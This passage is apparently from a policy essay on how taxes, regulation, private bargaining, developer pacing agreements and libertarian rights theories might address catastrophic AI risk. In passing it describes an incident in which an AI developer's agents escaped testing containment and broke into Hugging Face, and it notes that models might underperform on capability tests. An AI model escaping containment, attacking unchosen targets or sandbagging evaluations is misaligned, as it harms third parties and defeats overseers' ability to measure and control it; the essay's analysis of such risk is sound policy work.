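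Leigh lists four other reasons why societies underspend on survival:

- Future people can't vote, sue, bargain or buy insurance.
- Each country would like others to pay for safety that protects everybody.
- There is little data on disasters that have never happened, so people may underestimate the risk.
- Politicians get little credit for a disaster that they prevented.

Companies are responsible for very little of what Leigh lists. Voters and governments also neglect the future, free-ride and undervalue prevention, so most of the list helps explain why a government might set a Pigouvian tax too low.

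Free-riding alone could make the tax fail in the running example. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If its government taxed the developer accurately for the expected deaths of US residents but ignored deaths elsewhere, it would charge $4bn without the precaution and $0.4bn with it. The precaution would then save the developer $3.6bn in tax but cost it $5bn, so the developer would skip it, even though the precaution is worth its cost to the world as a whole.

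### What to tax

A carbon tax is fairly easy to design because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, but AI risk has no such unit. Faivre and Cen think a corrective tax should fall on something that is close to the harm, that officials can observe, and that the taxpayer can reduce. It is hard to find anything in AI development that meets all three conditions.

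Usage is easy to observe because AI companies already bill many customers by the token (a fragment of a word), so a government could tax each token. This tax would suit harms that grow with use, but it would miss the training of new models and most of their testing. For example, it would not have covered July's attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customer.

A tax on computing power would cover training and testing too. Large developers might avoid a tax on purchased computing by building their own data centres, as Faivre and Cen point out, but the tax could also cover computing that a company supplies to itself. The bigger problem is that a safe project can use as much computing power as a dangerous one. Suppose the tax costs the developer in the example $10bn. The developer then keeps $10bn if it skips the precaution and $5bn if it doesn't, as with the flat charge. If the precaution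 is longer testing, which uses computing power, the tax makes the precaution more expensive.

A tax on a model's capabilities would come closest to taxing the danger itself. A government could, for example, tax a model more heavily if it is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But developers do much of the testing that reveals such abilities, and a company taxed on every dangerous ability it finds has a reason to stop looking. Officials would have to run the tests themselves, and models might perform below their full ability on them.

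Faivre and Cen suggest getting round these problems by taxing something easy to measure and giving credits to companies that meet safety standards. A credit of more than $5bn for the precaution would persuade the developer to take it. But officials would first have to define adequate containment and check that the developer had put it in place. They would have to do the same to enforce a rule, so the tax would no longer save them much work.

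Perhaps because of these difficulties, actual proposals have other aims. Among those in the survey, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and Virginia's legislators have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can also redistribute AI's gains and pay for regulators, and a crude tax may be good enough for those purposes. But not everything they count as an externality would justify a corrective tax. When data centres push up a town's electricity bills, much of the residents' loss comes through a price, like the translator's loss in the first section. The case for a corrective tax is stronger where residents pay for power lines that the utility built for someone else.

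Catastrophic risk is on their list of externalities, but they describe its probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative".

### The first developer and the followers

Pigou's factory did $35 of damage with every ton, but AI developers may not add risk so evenly. The first one to reach a dangerous capability exposes the world to it before anyone has had time to prepare. Another developer that gets there six months later may add much less risk, because defenders have had time to fix the security flaws that such models exploit. But if the main danger is a careless or malicious operator, a tenth developer could add as much risk as the first, or more if it has weaker safeguards. There is little evidence to show which pattern is more likely.

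If the first developer does add more expected harm, a uniform tax can stop the wrong company. Suppose the first adds $100bn of expected harm and the second adds $10bn, and officials charge each the average, $55bn. The second developer expects to earn only $20bn, so it gives up, even though that would more than cover the harm it adds. The first expects to earn $60bn, so it goes ahead, even though its project does more harm than good after counting another $30bn of benefits to others. The right charges would be $100bn and $10bn, but to set them officials would need to know in advance which developer will be first, and the developers might not know that either.

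A tax does have one advantage when developers are racing each other. Gilson reports that Jones sees this race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each developer reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should race too. A company that slows down alone loses its position. If every competitor is taxed at the same rate for the risks it takes, none falls behind the others by paying, but developers in countries without the tax would escape it.

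Jones suggests taxing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train models, and spending the revenue on safety research. As an incentive for caution, this has all the faults of a tax on computing power. It would make more sense as a way to raise money, provided that the research works.

### How wrong the estimate can be

The charge in the running example is the probability of a catastrophe times $100tn. Nobody knows that probability, but officials can misjudge it by quite a lot without changing what the developer does. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the developer should proceed, but with the precaution. It will do so as long as the official estimate is between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 670.

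Below that range, the tax has no effect on the decision. At an estimate of 1 in 20,000, the developer would owe $5bn without the precaution and $0.5bn with it, so it would not spend $5bn on the precaution to save $4.5bn in tax. Above the range, the tax is too high. At 1 in 500, the developer would owe $20bn even with the precaution, so it cancels the project and society loses the $35bn it would have gained.

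The highest estimate that works is 27 times the lowest, which is a wide margin for error compared with most taxes. But the highest published estimate of the chance of a permanent disaster from AI is about 10,000 times the lowest. If officials' estimates for individual projects vary even a tenth as much, they can't count on choosing one that works.

### Prices and quantities

A government can limit a harmful activity instead of taxing it. If officials knew everything, the choice wouldn't matter. The factory would make seven tons whether they set a tax of $35 a ton or a limit of seven tons. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when officials don't know how much the activity is worth to the companies doing it.

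Suppose officials want to control tests in which developers switch off a model's safeguards. Each extra test in a month is worth less to the developers than the one before and adds more expected harm. The table shows the value and harm of test number x in two versions of this example. In both, officials expect ten tests to be best and set either the tax or the limit to produce that number. Then every test turns out to be worth $5m more to the developers than officials thought, which raises the best number to 11.

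| | Harm rises steeply | Harm rises gently |
|---|---|---|
| Value of test number x, as officials expect | $50m − $1m × x | $50m − $4m × x |
| Harm from test number x | $4m × x | $1m × x |
| Tax per test | $40m | $10m |
| Tests under the tax | 15 | 11.25 on average |
| Tests under the limit | 10 | 10 |
| Loss to society from the tax | $40m | $0.16m |
| Loss to society from the limit | $2.5m | $2.5m |

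When the harm from each additional test rises steeply, the tax leads to a large loss, because developers respond to their higher profits by running four tests too many, each more harmful than the last. The limit allows one test too few, which causes only a small loss. When the harm rises gently, the tax is nearly perfect and the limit is worse. If b is the rate at which the value of another test falls, and h is the rate at which its harm rises, the loss under the tax is (h/b)² times the loss under the limit. Officials should therefore prefer a limit when the harm rises faster than the value falls, and a tax when it rises more slowly.

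Many people expect catastrophic AI risk to look like the first column. A model that can't quite break out of a sealed computing environment may do no harm outside it, while a slightly more capable one may do a great deal. If harm rises that sharply past some threshold, a government will want to keep developers well short of it, and a tax only makes approaching it more expensive.

The argument for limits is weaker because officials don't know the threshold of capability at which the harm would occur. If it could be anywhere over a wide range, each small increase in capability adds a small chance of crossing it, so the *expected* harm rises gradually even though the actual harm would come all at once. The more uncertain the threshold, the more gradually expected harm rises and the weaker Weitzman's reason for preferring a limit. That reason is strongest for specific dangers when tests can roughly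 locate the threshold.

The dispute over probabilities doesn't settle which policy is better either. In Weitzman's analysis, if officials misjudge the harm by the same amount for every test, they end up with the wrong number of tests under either policy, and the loss is the same. The choice between the policies depends instead on how developers react to information that officials don't have.

### When developers and officials disagree about the risk

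In Weitzman's model, companies know their own costs better than officials do. AI developers may also disagree with officials about the harm itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A single developer has designed an AI product that may hurt people who don't use it. In the first period, it can sell the product to everyone or to a limited group. A limited release works as a test, and a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. In the second period, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the product. The developer is more optimistic than society about the harm and counts at most its own share of it, which is that of one household among millions. Without regulation, it releases the product too widely at first and sometimes keeps selling it when it should be withdrawn.

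A tax on actual harm, payable after the event, solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is too optimistic. In the running example, a developer that would have to pay for all $100tn of damage, but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, expects to owe $1bn on average. The precaution would reduce that by only $0.9bn, so the developer would not spend $5bn on it.

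A tax on expected harm, payable in advance, avoids this problem because officials use their own estimate of the harm. But optimistic developers would still want to test on too many people in the first period, because they think a test will probably bring good news and so overvalue testing. Officials could correct for this by charging optimists more, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist. A single rate set for the average developer would be wrong for most of the others.

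Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct regulation works better. If the expected harm is low, the regulator lets the developer sell to everyone immediately. If it is high, the regulator caps the number of people the developer can test the product on, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the cap allows.

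They also consider limited liability, which protects a company's owners from debts larger than the company can pay. In that version, no tax can exceed the developer's revenue from sales. A tax on actual harm then fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm still works for the final release but not for the test, while the cap and the approval work for both.

This result supports approval rules, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The best policy is defined by the regulator's beliefs, so the model can't show what happens if the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer's optimism is justified. Harm is assumed to be proportional to the number of users, which fits misinformation better than a catastrophe that one copy of a model could cause. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw a product in the second period with no further damage.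 If it can't, the test has no purpose, and the best the regulator can do is permit products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

A tax and a rule also differ less than they seem to. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the rule with a tax that charges the same amount on every sale. They acknowledge that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number would work as well as the rule, though few people would say that such a tax leaves the decision to the market.

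The paper's policy advice has changed since it first appeared. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that approval rules were not enough, and that combining mandatory testing with liability for harm came close to the best outcome, even with limited liability. In that version, the developer also chose how novel to make its product, and an approval rule left it free to choose something too risky. The 2026 model begins after that choice and adds the disagreement about risk, so the two versions can give different advice without either being mistaken.

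Some developers restrict releases even though no law requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026 to learn about its risks. They treat this as evidence that their economic model is realistic. A defender of free markets could cite it as evidence that companies will run such tests voluntarily, although the economic model predicts that companies will still include too many people in them.

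In the model, a small enough test does almost no harm. OpenAI's test in July had no outside users, so a cap on outside users would not have prevented the break-in. A charge for the risk of escape might have prevented it, if OpenAI had expected the charge to cost more than better containment. Officials could also have required better containment directly, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

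## The Coasean case for private bargaining

A tax and a rule both put the burden on whoever does the harm. Ronald Coase objected to this in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that if a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, stopping the smoke harms the factory. He called the problem "reciprocal" and thought economists should ask which harm is more serious. If the law clearly defines each party's rights, the parties can often settle this by bargaining, without an official having to estimate either harm.

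### A bakery and its neighbour

Suppose a bakery runs noisy mixers at night, and the woman next door would pay $100 a week for quiet. The bakery could soundproof its walls for $60 a week, or she could get the same quiet by fitting thicker windows for $25 a week.

If the bakery has the right to make noise, she buys the windows. If she has the right to quiet, the bakery pays her between $25 and $60 a week to fit the windows and accept the noise. The law determines who pays, but they choose the cheapest solution either way. A tax of $100 a week on the noise would do worse, because the bakery would avoid it by spending $60 a week on soundproofing, $35 more than the windows cost.

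Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the steer only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs.

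Economists call this result the Coase theorem. The historian of economics Medema (2020) states it in two parts. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they reach an efficient outcome no matter who starts with the rights. But that outcome is the same in each case only if, roughly, what they would pay for something doesn't depend on how much money they have.

That extra condition hardly matters for windows, but it does for large risks. At $10m per statistical life, avoiding a 10% chance of death is worth about $1m. Most people don't have $1m, so if developers held the right to impose such a risk, the public couldn't afford to pay them not to. If the public held the right, many people would refuse to sell it at any price.

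### What bargaining costs

Coase called the assumption that bargaining has no costs "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The costs of doing this are called transaction costs, and if they exceed the gains from a deal, no deal happens. In that case, it does affect the outcome who the law first gives the right to.

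For Coase, the question was therefore which arrangement deals with the harm at the lowest cost: bargaining, a single firm that owns both activities, government regulation, or putting up with the harm. He believed that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he added that this belief didn't settle where regulation should stop. He also thought regulation was particularly likely to help where many people are involved, as with smoke. Opponents of AI regulation can cite Coase when they demand that institutions be compared, but not when they presume that bargaining will take care of a risk to everybody.

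Even when only two companies are involved, bargaining can fail at the first step on Coase's list, finding out whom to deal with. Hugging Face could not have bargained with OpenAI before July's break-in, because neither company knew that OpenAI's agents would target Hugging Face.

Coase's point about the windows applies to some AI risks. A company that fixes the security flaws in its servers protects itself against every attacker, human or machine, and this may cost less than making every AI model in the world harmless. But it is much harder to think of anything an ordinary household could buy to protect itself from a worldwide catastrophe.

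### A bargain among eight billion people

In the running example, the precaution prevents $90bn of expected harm, or $11.25 for each of the world's 8 billion people. It costs $5bn, or 63 cents each. If bargaining were free, people would pay the developer to take the precaution. But each person gains only about $10.63 from the deal, so it isn't worth making if reaching agreement costs more than that per person. At the average American wage, 20 minutes spent reading the contract would use up the gain.

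People also have a reason to free ride. Each gets the $11.25 of extra safety whether or not they contribute, so each does best if everyone else pays. The deal doesn't need everybody, since 444 million people paying the full $11.25 would raise $5bn, but each of them would also prefer to leave it to the others.

If the public held the right instead, the developer would have to buy permission from every person, and anyone could become what economists call a holdout by waiting to agree last and demanding most of the profit.

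Paying for caution creates another problem. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay more, but he treated such tactics as preliminaries that don't affect the final result. That is reasonable for two neighbours who will settle eventually. With AI, the public would be willing to pay up to $90bn for a precaution that costs $5bn. A developer that had always intended to take the precaution could pretend otherwise, and new companies could start dangerous projects to collect payments for making them safer.

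Future people can't sign the contract. Those who care about later generations could pay on their behalf, but they would have the same reason to free-ride. The level of safety spending that Jones found best nearly doubled once he counted future people, so even a perfect bargain among the living might fund only about half the safety spending it should.

Private bargaining also depends on enforcement. A developer could promise to compensate everyone if its model caused a disaster, but after an extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. If AI systems overthrew governments, the property rights that give the promise its value would disappear too. A useful contract would have to cover what the developer does before a disaster, such as how it contains its models, and somebody would have to inspect that work while the courts still function.

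### Assurance contracts

Defenders of private bargaining can answer part of the free-rider problem with an assurance contract, in which people pledge money on the condition that pledges reach a target, and get it back if they don't. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. Suppose an organiser asks a billion people for $5 each to pay for the precaution. Nobody who signs loses $5 if the deal fails, and each signer gains $6.25 if it succeeds. But a person who expects enough others to sign still does better by staying out, which gains them $11.25.

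Alex Tabarrok, one of the market economists who signed "We Must Act Now", proposed an improvement in 1998 called the dominant assurance contract. If the deal fails, the organiser pays everyone who signed a small bonus, say 50 cents. Suppose the organiser invites exactly a billion people and needs all of them to sign. If anyone else refuses, a person gets 50 cents for signing and nothing for refusing. If everyone else signs, that person gains $6.25 by signing. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do.

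This ingenious idea doesn't work well with a billion people. Some will refuse, misunderstand the offer or never hear of it, so the organiser has to set the target below the number of people invited, which makes free riding worthwhile again. If the deal fell just short of the target, the organiser would owe about $500m in bonuses. The organiser would also have to persuade a billion people that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, when experts disagree widely about such numbers, and then do the same for the next project.

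A few hundred technology companies worried about break-ins could use such a contract far more easily, because each has millions of dollars at stake and its own lawyers. For catastrophes, a rich donor could pay the $5bn, but this would be charity, since the donor's own share of the benefit is $11.25. A government could also pay, but it would use taxes, which nobody agrees to individually.

### A bargain among developers

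There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they know each other. They could agree that each will slow down if the others do, and the number of parties would not be an obstacle.

However, such an agreement reflects only what the developers care about. In the running example, a single company that owned every AI laboratory in the world would still skip the $5bn precaution if it paid for none of the harm. An agreement helps where developers already want to be more careful but competition stops them.

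In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones, but they couldn't commit their companies to anything.

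Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

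He said this would not mean halting training, and he committed Anthropic to the first step whatever the others did. In Coase's terms, the evaluators reduce the transaction cost of checking that everyone keeps to the deal, which could otherwise be prohibitive. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

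The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. As with airbags, this argument holds for dangers to customers but not to outsiders.

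A developer that stays out of the agreement can win customers from those that slow down, so a single large holdout could undo it. Amodei seems to accept this. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which opposes the plan, quotes his view that regulation works best because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

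### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law makes the second step risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

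Whether developers need an antitrust waiver depends on what they want to discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials see no need for one if companies only want to cooperate on safety. A 2014 federal policy statement already accepts the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks without a waiver. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, the kind of agreement that would relieve the pressure to race.

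Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law would allow AI developers to make an agreement to prevent a catastrophe. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who thinks the developers' own statements have put them in a difficult position, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that such an agreement increases output and is lawful. His argument makes economic sense if the danger is real, but a company relying on it would take a large legal risk.

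Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of a paid subscription. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for regulation, Huamani reports in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement, and public posts like Elon Musk's, which said "Dario is right", don't set a pace for any company. Still, if a few posts can lead to a class action, signing a detailed contract would carry much more legal risk.

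An exemption would remove this risk. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. This request sounds considerably broader than Amodei's narrow waiver.

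Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opposes any such exemption. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a post in which Hawley asked why executives who say their products may end the world should get an exemption "as a reward". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley said "No to them colluding any further" at a Senate hearing on September 30. He would make the companies pay for the damage their agents do.

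Hawley is right that an exemption could be worth a great deal to the companies. But his objection doesn't account for the possibility that each company wants to slow down and can't afford to do it alone. Liability might help with this problem if it made recklessness expensive for every competitor.

### The danger of a cartel

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith warned that when people in the same trade meet, their conversation tends to end in a conspiracy against the public. AI developers could profit from slower progress even if it did nothing for safety. If slower progress kept a model competitive for a year, instead of the six months or so that Cochrane mentioned, its developer would have about twice as long to earn back its cost.

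The developers could also use safety rules against smaller rivals. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic adopts a constraint and then asks governments to impose it on others. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. The suspicion is reasonable, but someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want the rules to cover every competitor. Since either motive could explain the request, it makes more sense to judge the terms of the agreement.

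The terms can even make products worse. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1bn because they had worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on a safety standard that none of them would exceed. An agreement that sets published minimum standards and leaves everyone free to exceed them carries much less of this risk than one that fixes release dates.

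The running example suggests how much cartel behaviour might be tolerable. Suppose an agreement also raised prices, which cut the benefits to others from $30bn to $15bn without increasing the developer's earnings. If the agreement secured the precaution, society would gain $20bn from the project instead of losing $50bn. If it only raised prices, the loss would grow to $65bn. So when the risk is this large, an agreement that raises prices somewhat can still be worth having, provided that outsiders can check that it secures the precaution.

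### Developments up to December 2026

The checking has begun, but not quite as promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says developers are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1bn over five years. That is cheap next to a $5bn precaution on a single project, but an evaluator paid that much by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient.

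Amodei's second essay relies less on agreement among companies. It outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and regulate the pace of development more generally. The law would bind holdouts, unlike the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports similar evaluators but is voluntary. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" by the accord.

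Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a post in which Amodei says the company delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. This is some evidence that a developer can slow down without an agreement. But in September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and a company that gave up that much time on its own would probably lose its place at the frontier.

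## Libertarian rights and the imposition of risk

Taxes, limits and bargains all depend on comparing an activity's benefits with its harms. Some libertarians think the first question should instead be whether a developer may impose a harm at all, because they believe people have rights that others may not violate for the sake of a greater total benefit.

### Rights before efficiency

Most of them rely on the non-aggression principle, the rule that people may use force only against those who first use or threaten it. Applying it requires knowing who owns what. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private courts and police to replace the state, argued in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) that people own their bodies, any unowned resources they are the first to use, and whatever others freely give or sell them. He defined aggression as physically invading any of these.

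Economists often judge a project by the compensation test, which it passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Stealing a painting passes the test if the burglar values it more than its owner does. The project in the running example also passes with the $5bn precaution, because society gains $35bn. But it still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, who get no benefit from compensation that is never paid.

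Rothbard criticised Coase on similar grounds. In his example, smoke from a railway damages a farmer's orchard. Even if the railway installs the same smoke filter whoever holds the right, who pays for it matters a great deal to the farmer. The farmer might also love the orchard so much that he would refuse any offer below $1m for it, yet be unable to raise $1m to pay the railway to stop. Coase's followers can accept this second point, since the stricter version of the theorem already assumes that wealth doesn't affect what people will pay. Rothbard's more basic complaint was that Coase's followers claim to be neutral while assuming, without argument, that the law should aim at efficiency.

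Starting from rights doesn't always protect outsiders better. Rothbard argued that a company that ruins its rival by selling a better razor blade has not invaded the rival's property, because people own their property but not its market value. The same reasoning applies to the translator who loses work to software, and leads to the economists' usual conclusion about lost jobs. Rothbard also thought that costs to different people can't be added up, so for him the $50bn that society loses when the developer skips the precaution would not justify using force. To justify it, someone would have to show that the developer is violating a right.

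### Rothbard's overt act

In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard insisted that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may answer it with force. A chapter of the book, republished as Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, uses the example of Prohibition, whose supporters argued that banning alcohol was self-defence because drinking makes crime more likely. The same reasoning would let a government force everyone to take vitamins if a lack of them made people irritable. Rothbard thought that once vague, future dangers justify force, any tyranny becomes excusable. Cochrane's fear that AI regulators would turn to censorship is similar.

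Rothbard's 1982 article sets further conditions for liability. The victim must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person's act caused the injury, and statistical evidence isn't enough. Employers aren't liable for wrongs they didn't order their employees to commit. Rothbard also considers safety regulations a form of aggression, because they bind people who have harmed nobody. A building code, for example, burdens builders whose buildings have never collapsed. He held that visible smoke crossing a boundary is aggression, but an article on Econlib argues that these conditions undo his strict position on pollution in practice.

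Under these rules, Hugging Face would have a good claim over July's break-in. Rothbard held people liable for accidental invasions, such as a shot fired in self-defence that hits a bystander. The claim would be against the individuals who ran the test, since he denied that a corporation can act. Those individuals could hardly rely on the rule about employees, because a program seems closer to the gun in his example than to a person with their own responsibilities.

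But nobody could have required better containment beforehand. Rothbard quoted the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who said that an overt act must be "more than 'risky'" and that the person must specifically intend a crime. AI developers don't intend a catastrophe, so on this strict view the public may not restrain them even if the chance of one is 9 in 10.

Rothbard expected people to object that this leaves them in too much danger. He answered that life is always risky and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If the law lets you strike first at a neighbour who frightens you, you are safer but your neighbour is less safe. This is true of two nervous neighbours, but the precaution in the running example costs money and removes nine-tenths of the danger. Rothbard also said that nobody can measure or add up different people's risks. If so, he couldn't know that the law never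 reduces the total.

### Weapons and laboratories

Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, apply the principle to things that could kill bystanders. They ask whether the owner of a weapon could confine its damage to aggressors. This is possible with a pistol or a bazooka but not with a hydrogen bomb on Earth, so a city may ban the bomb even if its owner only wants to look at it. Aircraft, nuclear power stations and laboratories that study deadly viruses would also kill bystanders in the worst case, but Block and Block allow them because they are not weapons.

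AI is hard to place in this scheme. A general-purpose model resembles the virus laboratory. A model built to attack computer networks is more like a weapon, but its owner may be able to aim it, as with the bazooka. The public could therefore restrain a developer only if its model were a weapon nobody could aim. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to this in July, when they attacked a target nobody had chosen for them.

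This scheme takes almost no account of the size of the risk. It would allow a laboratory with a 1 in 10 chance of starting a pandemic but ban a bomb that its owner will never set off. The people at risk have little reason to care whether what might kill them counts as a weapon.

Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, reject even the ban on the bomb. They argue that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is a status, not an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, they say, but it isn't an imminent attack. Likewise, they argue, a battered wife can't claim self-defence if she kills her husband in his sleep, even if he will very likely beat her again. They add that if neighbours could ban a bomb because it frightens them, they could also ban a rifle.

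Fegley and Dominiak would instead let property owners agree on rules about weapons and let people choose which community to live in. This could work for rifles, but a worldwide catastrophe would reach every community.

### The dilemma about risk

The philosopher Peter Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that theories of natural rights in the tradition of John Locke are too strict about pollution, but may be too lax about unwanted risks that end up doing no damage. Rothbard's rules illustrate both problems. Under them, visible smoke that drifts onto someone else's land is aggression even if it does no further damage (unless the polluter was there first), but imposing a 1 in 10 risk of killing millions of people is not aggression until the deaths occur.

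Matt Zwolinski, another philosopher, turned this into a dilemma, which the blog post *Smith v. Zwolinski Again* quotes. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. If every risk to others is aggression, he has wronged you, but so has every driver who might have a heart attack at the wheel. If a risk is aggression only when it causes harm, driving is allowed, but so is what the man did if the chamber was empty. Most people judge a risk by its size, how important the activity is and how burdensome the safer alternatives are. Zwolinski objects that an absolute ban on aggression gives these considerations no weight.

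In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, the libertarian writer George H. Smith says it is easy to distinguish pointing a gun at someone from exposing them to the risk of a car or plane crash. He considers pointing a gun a deliberate threat, so the victim may respond before the gunman pulls the trigger, however many bullets are in the gun. Crashes, he says, are accidents, and people who dislike the risk can give up driving or move away from flight paths.

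This explains why roulette is wrong, but it sets no limit on accidental risks. A company that carelessly ran a 9 in 10 chance of catastrophe would be in the same category as a careful driver. People also can't escape a worldwide risk by moving away, and *Smith v. Zwolinski Again* points out that they haven't consented to a risk they can't avoid. If intention is what matters, the public can't restrain AI developers whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

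### Nozick's middle position

Robert Nozick had already looked for a position between the two extremes in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described each person's rights as a boundary and asked what should happen when someone crosses it, or risks crossing it, without permission.

The most permissive policy would allow every boundary crossing as long as the victim receives full compensation, meaning enough to be as well off as before. Nozick objected mainly that this policy would cause fear. If anyone could break your arm and pay for it afterwards, you would worry about it even if you were sure of getting the money. People who worried but escaped injury would get nothing, because no particular attacker caused their fear.

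He also thought full compensation divides the gains unfairly. With the precaution, the expected harm in the running example is $1.25 per person. If the developer paid everyone that amount, it would spend $10bn and keep a profit of $5bn. In a voluntary deal, people could ask for part of the $5bn, but full compensation gives them only the least they would accept. It is also impossible to compensate people who die.

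The opposite policy would forbid every risky act unless everyone at risk had agreed to it. But a driver can't find everyone he might hit, let alone bargain with them. Most risky acts hurt nobody, so this policy would mostly restrict people who would have done no harm. Nozick doubted that a society with such a policy could count as free.

He therefore allowed some crossings with compensation, when getting consent first would cost too much and people who expected compensation wouldn't be afraid. People could forbid acts that remained frightening even with compensation. They could also forbid a risky act if it was too dangerous, or if the person doing it couldn't pay for the damage. He didn't settle how dangerous an act had to be before people could forbid it.

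People who forbid a risky activity for their own safety may owe compensation to those they restrict. In Nozick's example, others may stop a man with epilepsy from driving, even though he might never have a seizure on the road, but they must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. This duty covers important activities that nearly everyone does. Nozick meant it to exclude people who want to play Russian roulette on others or use an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process.

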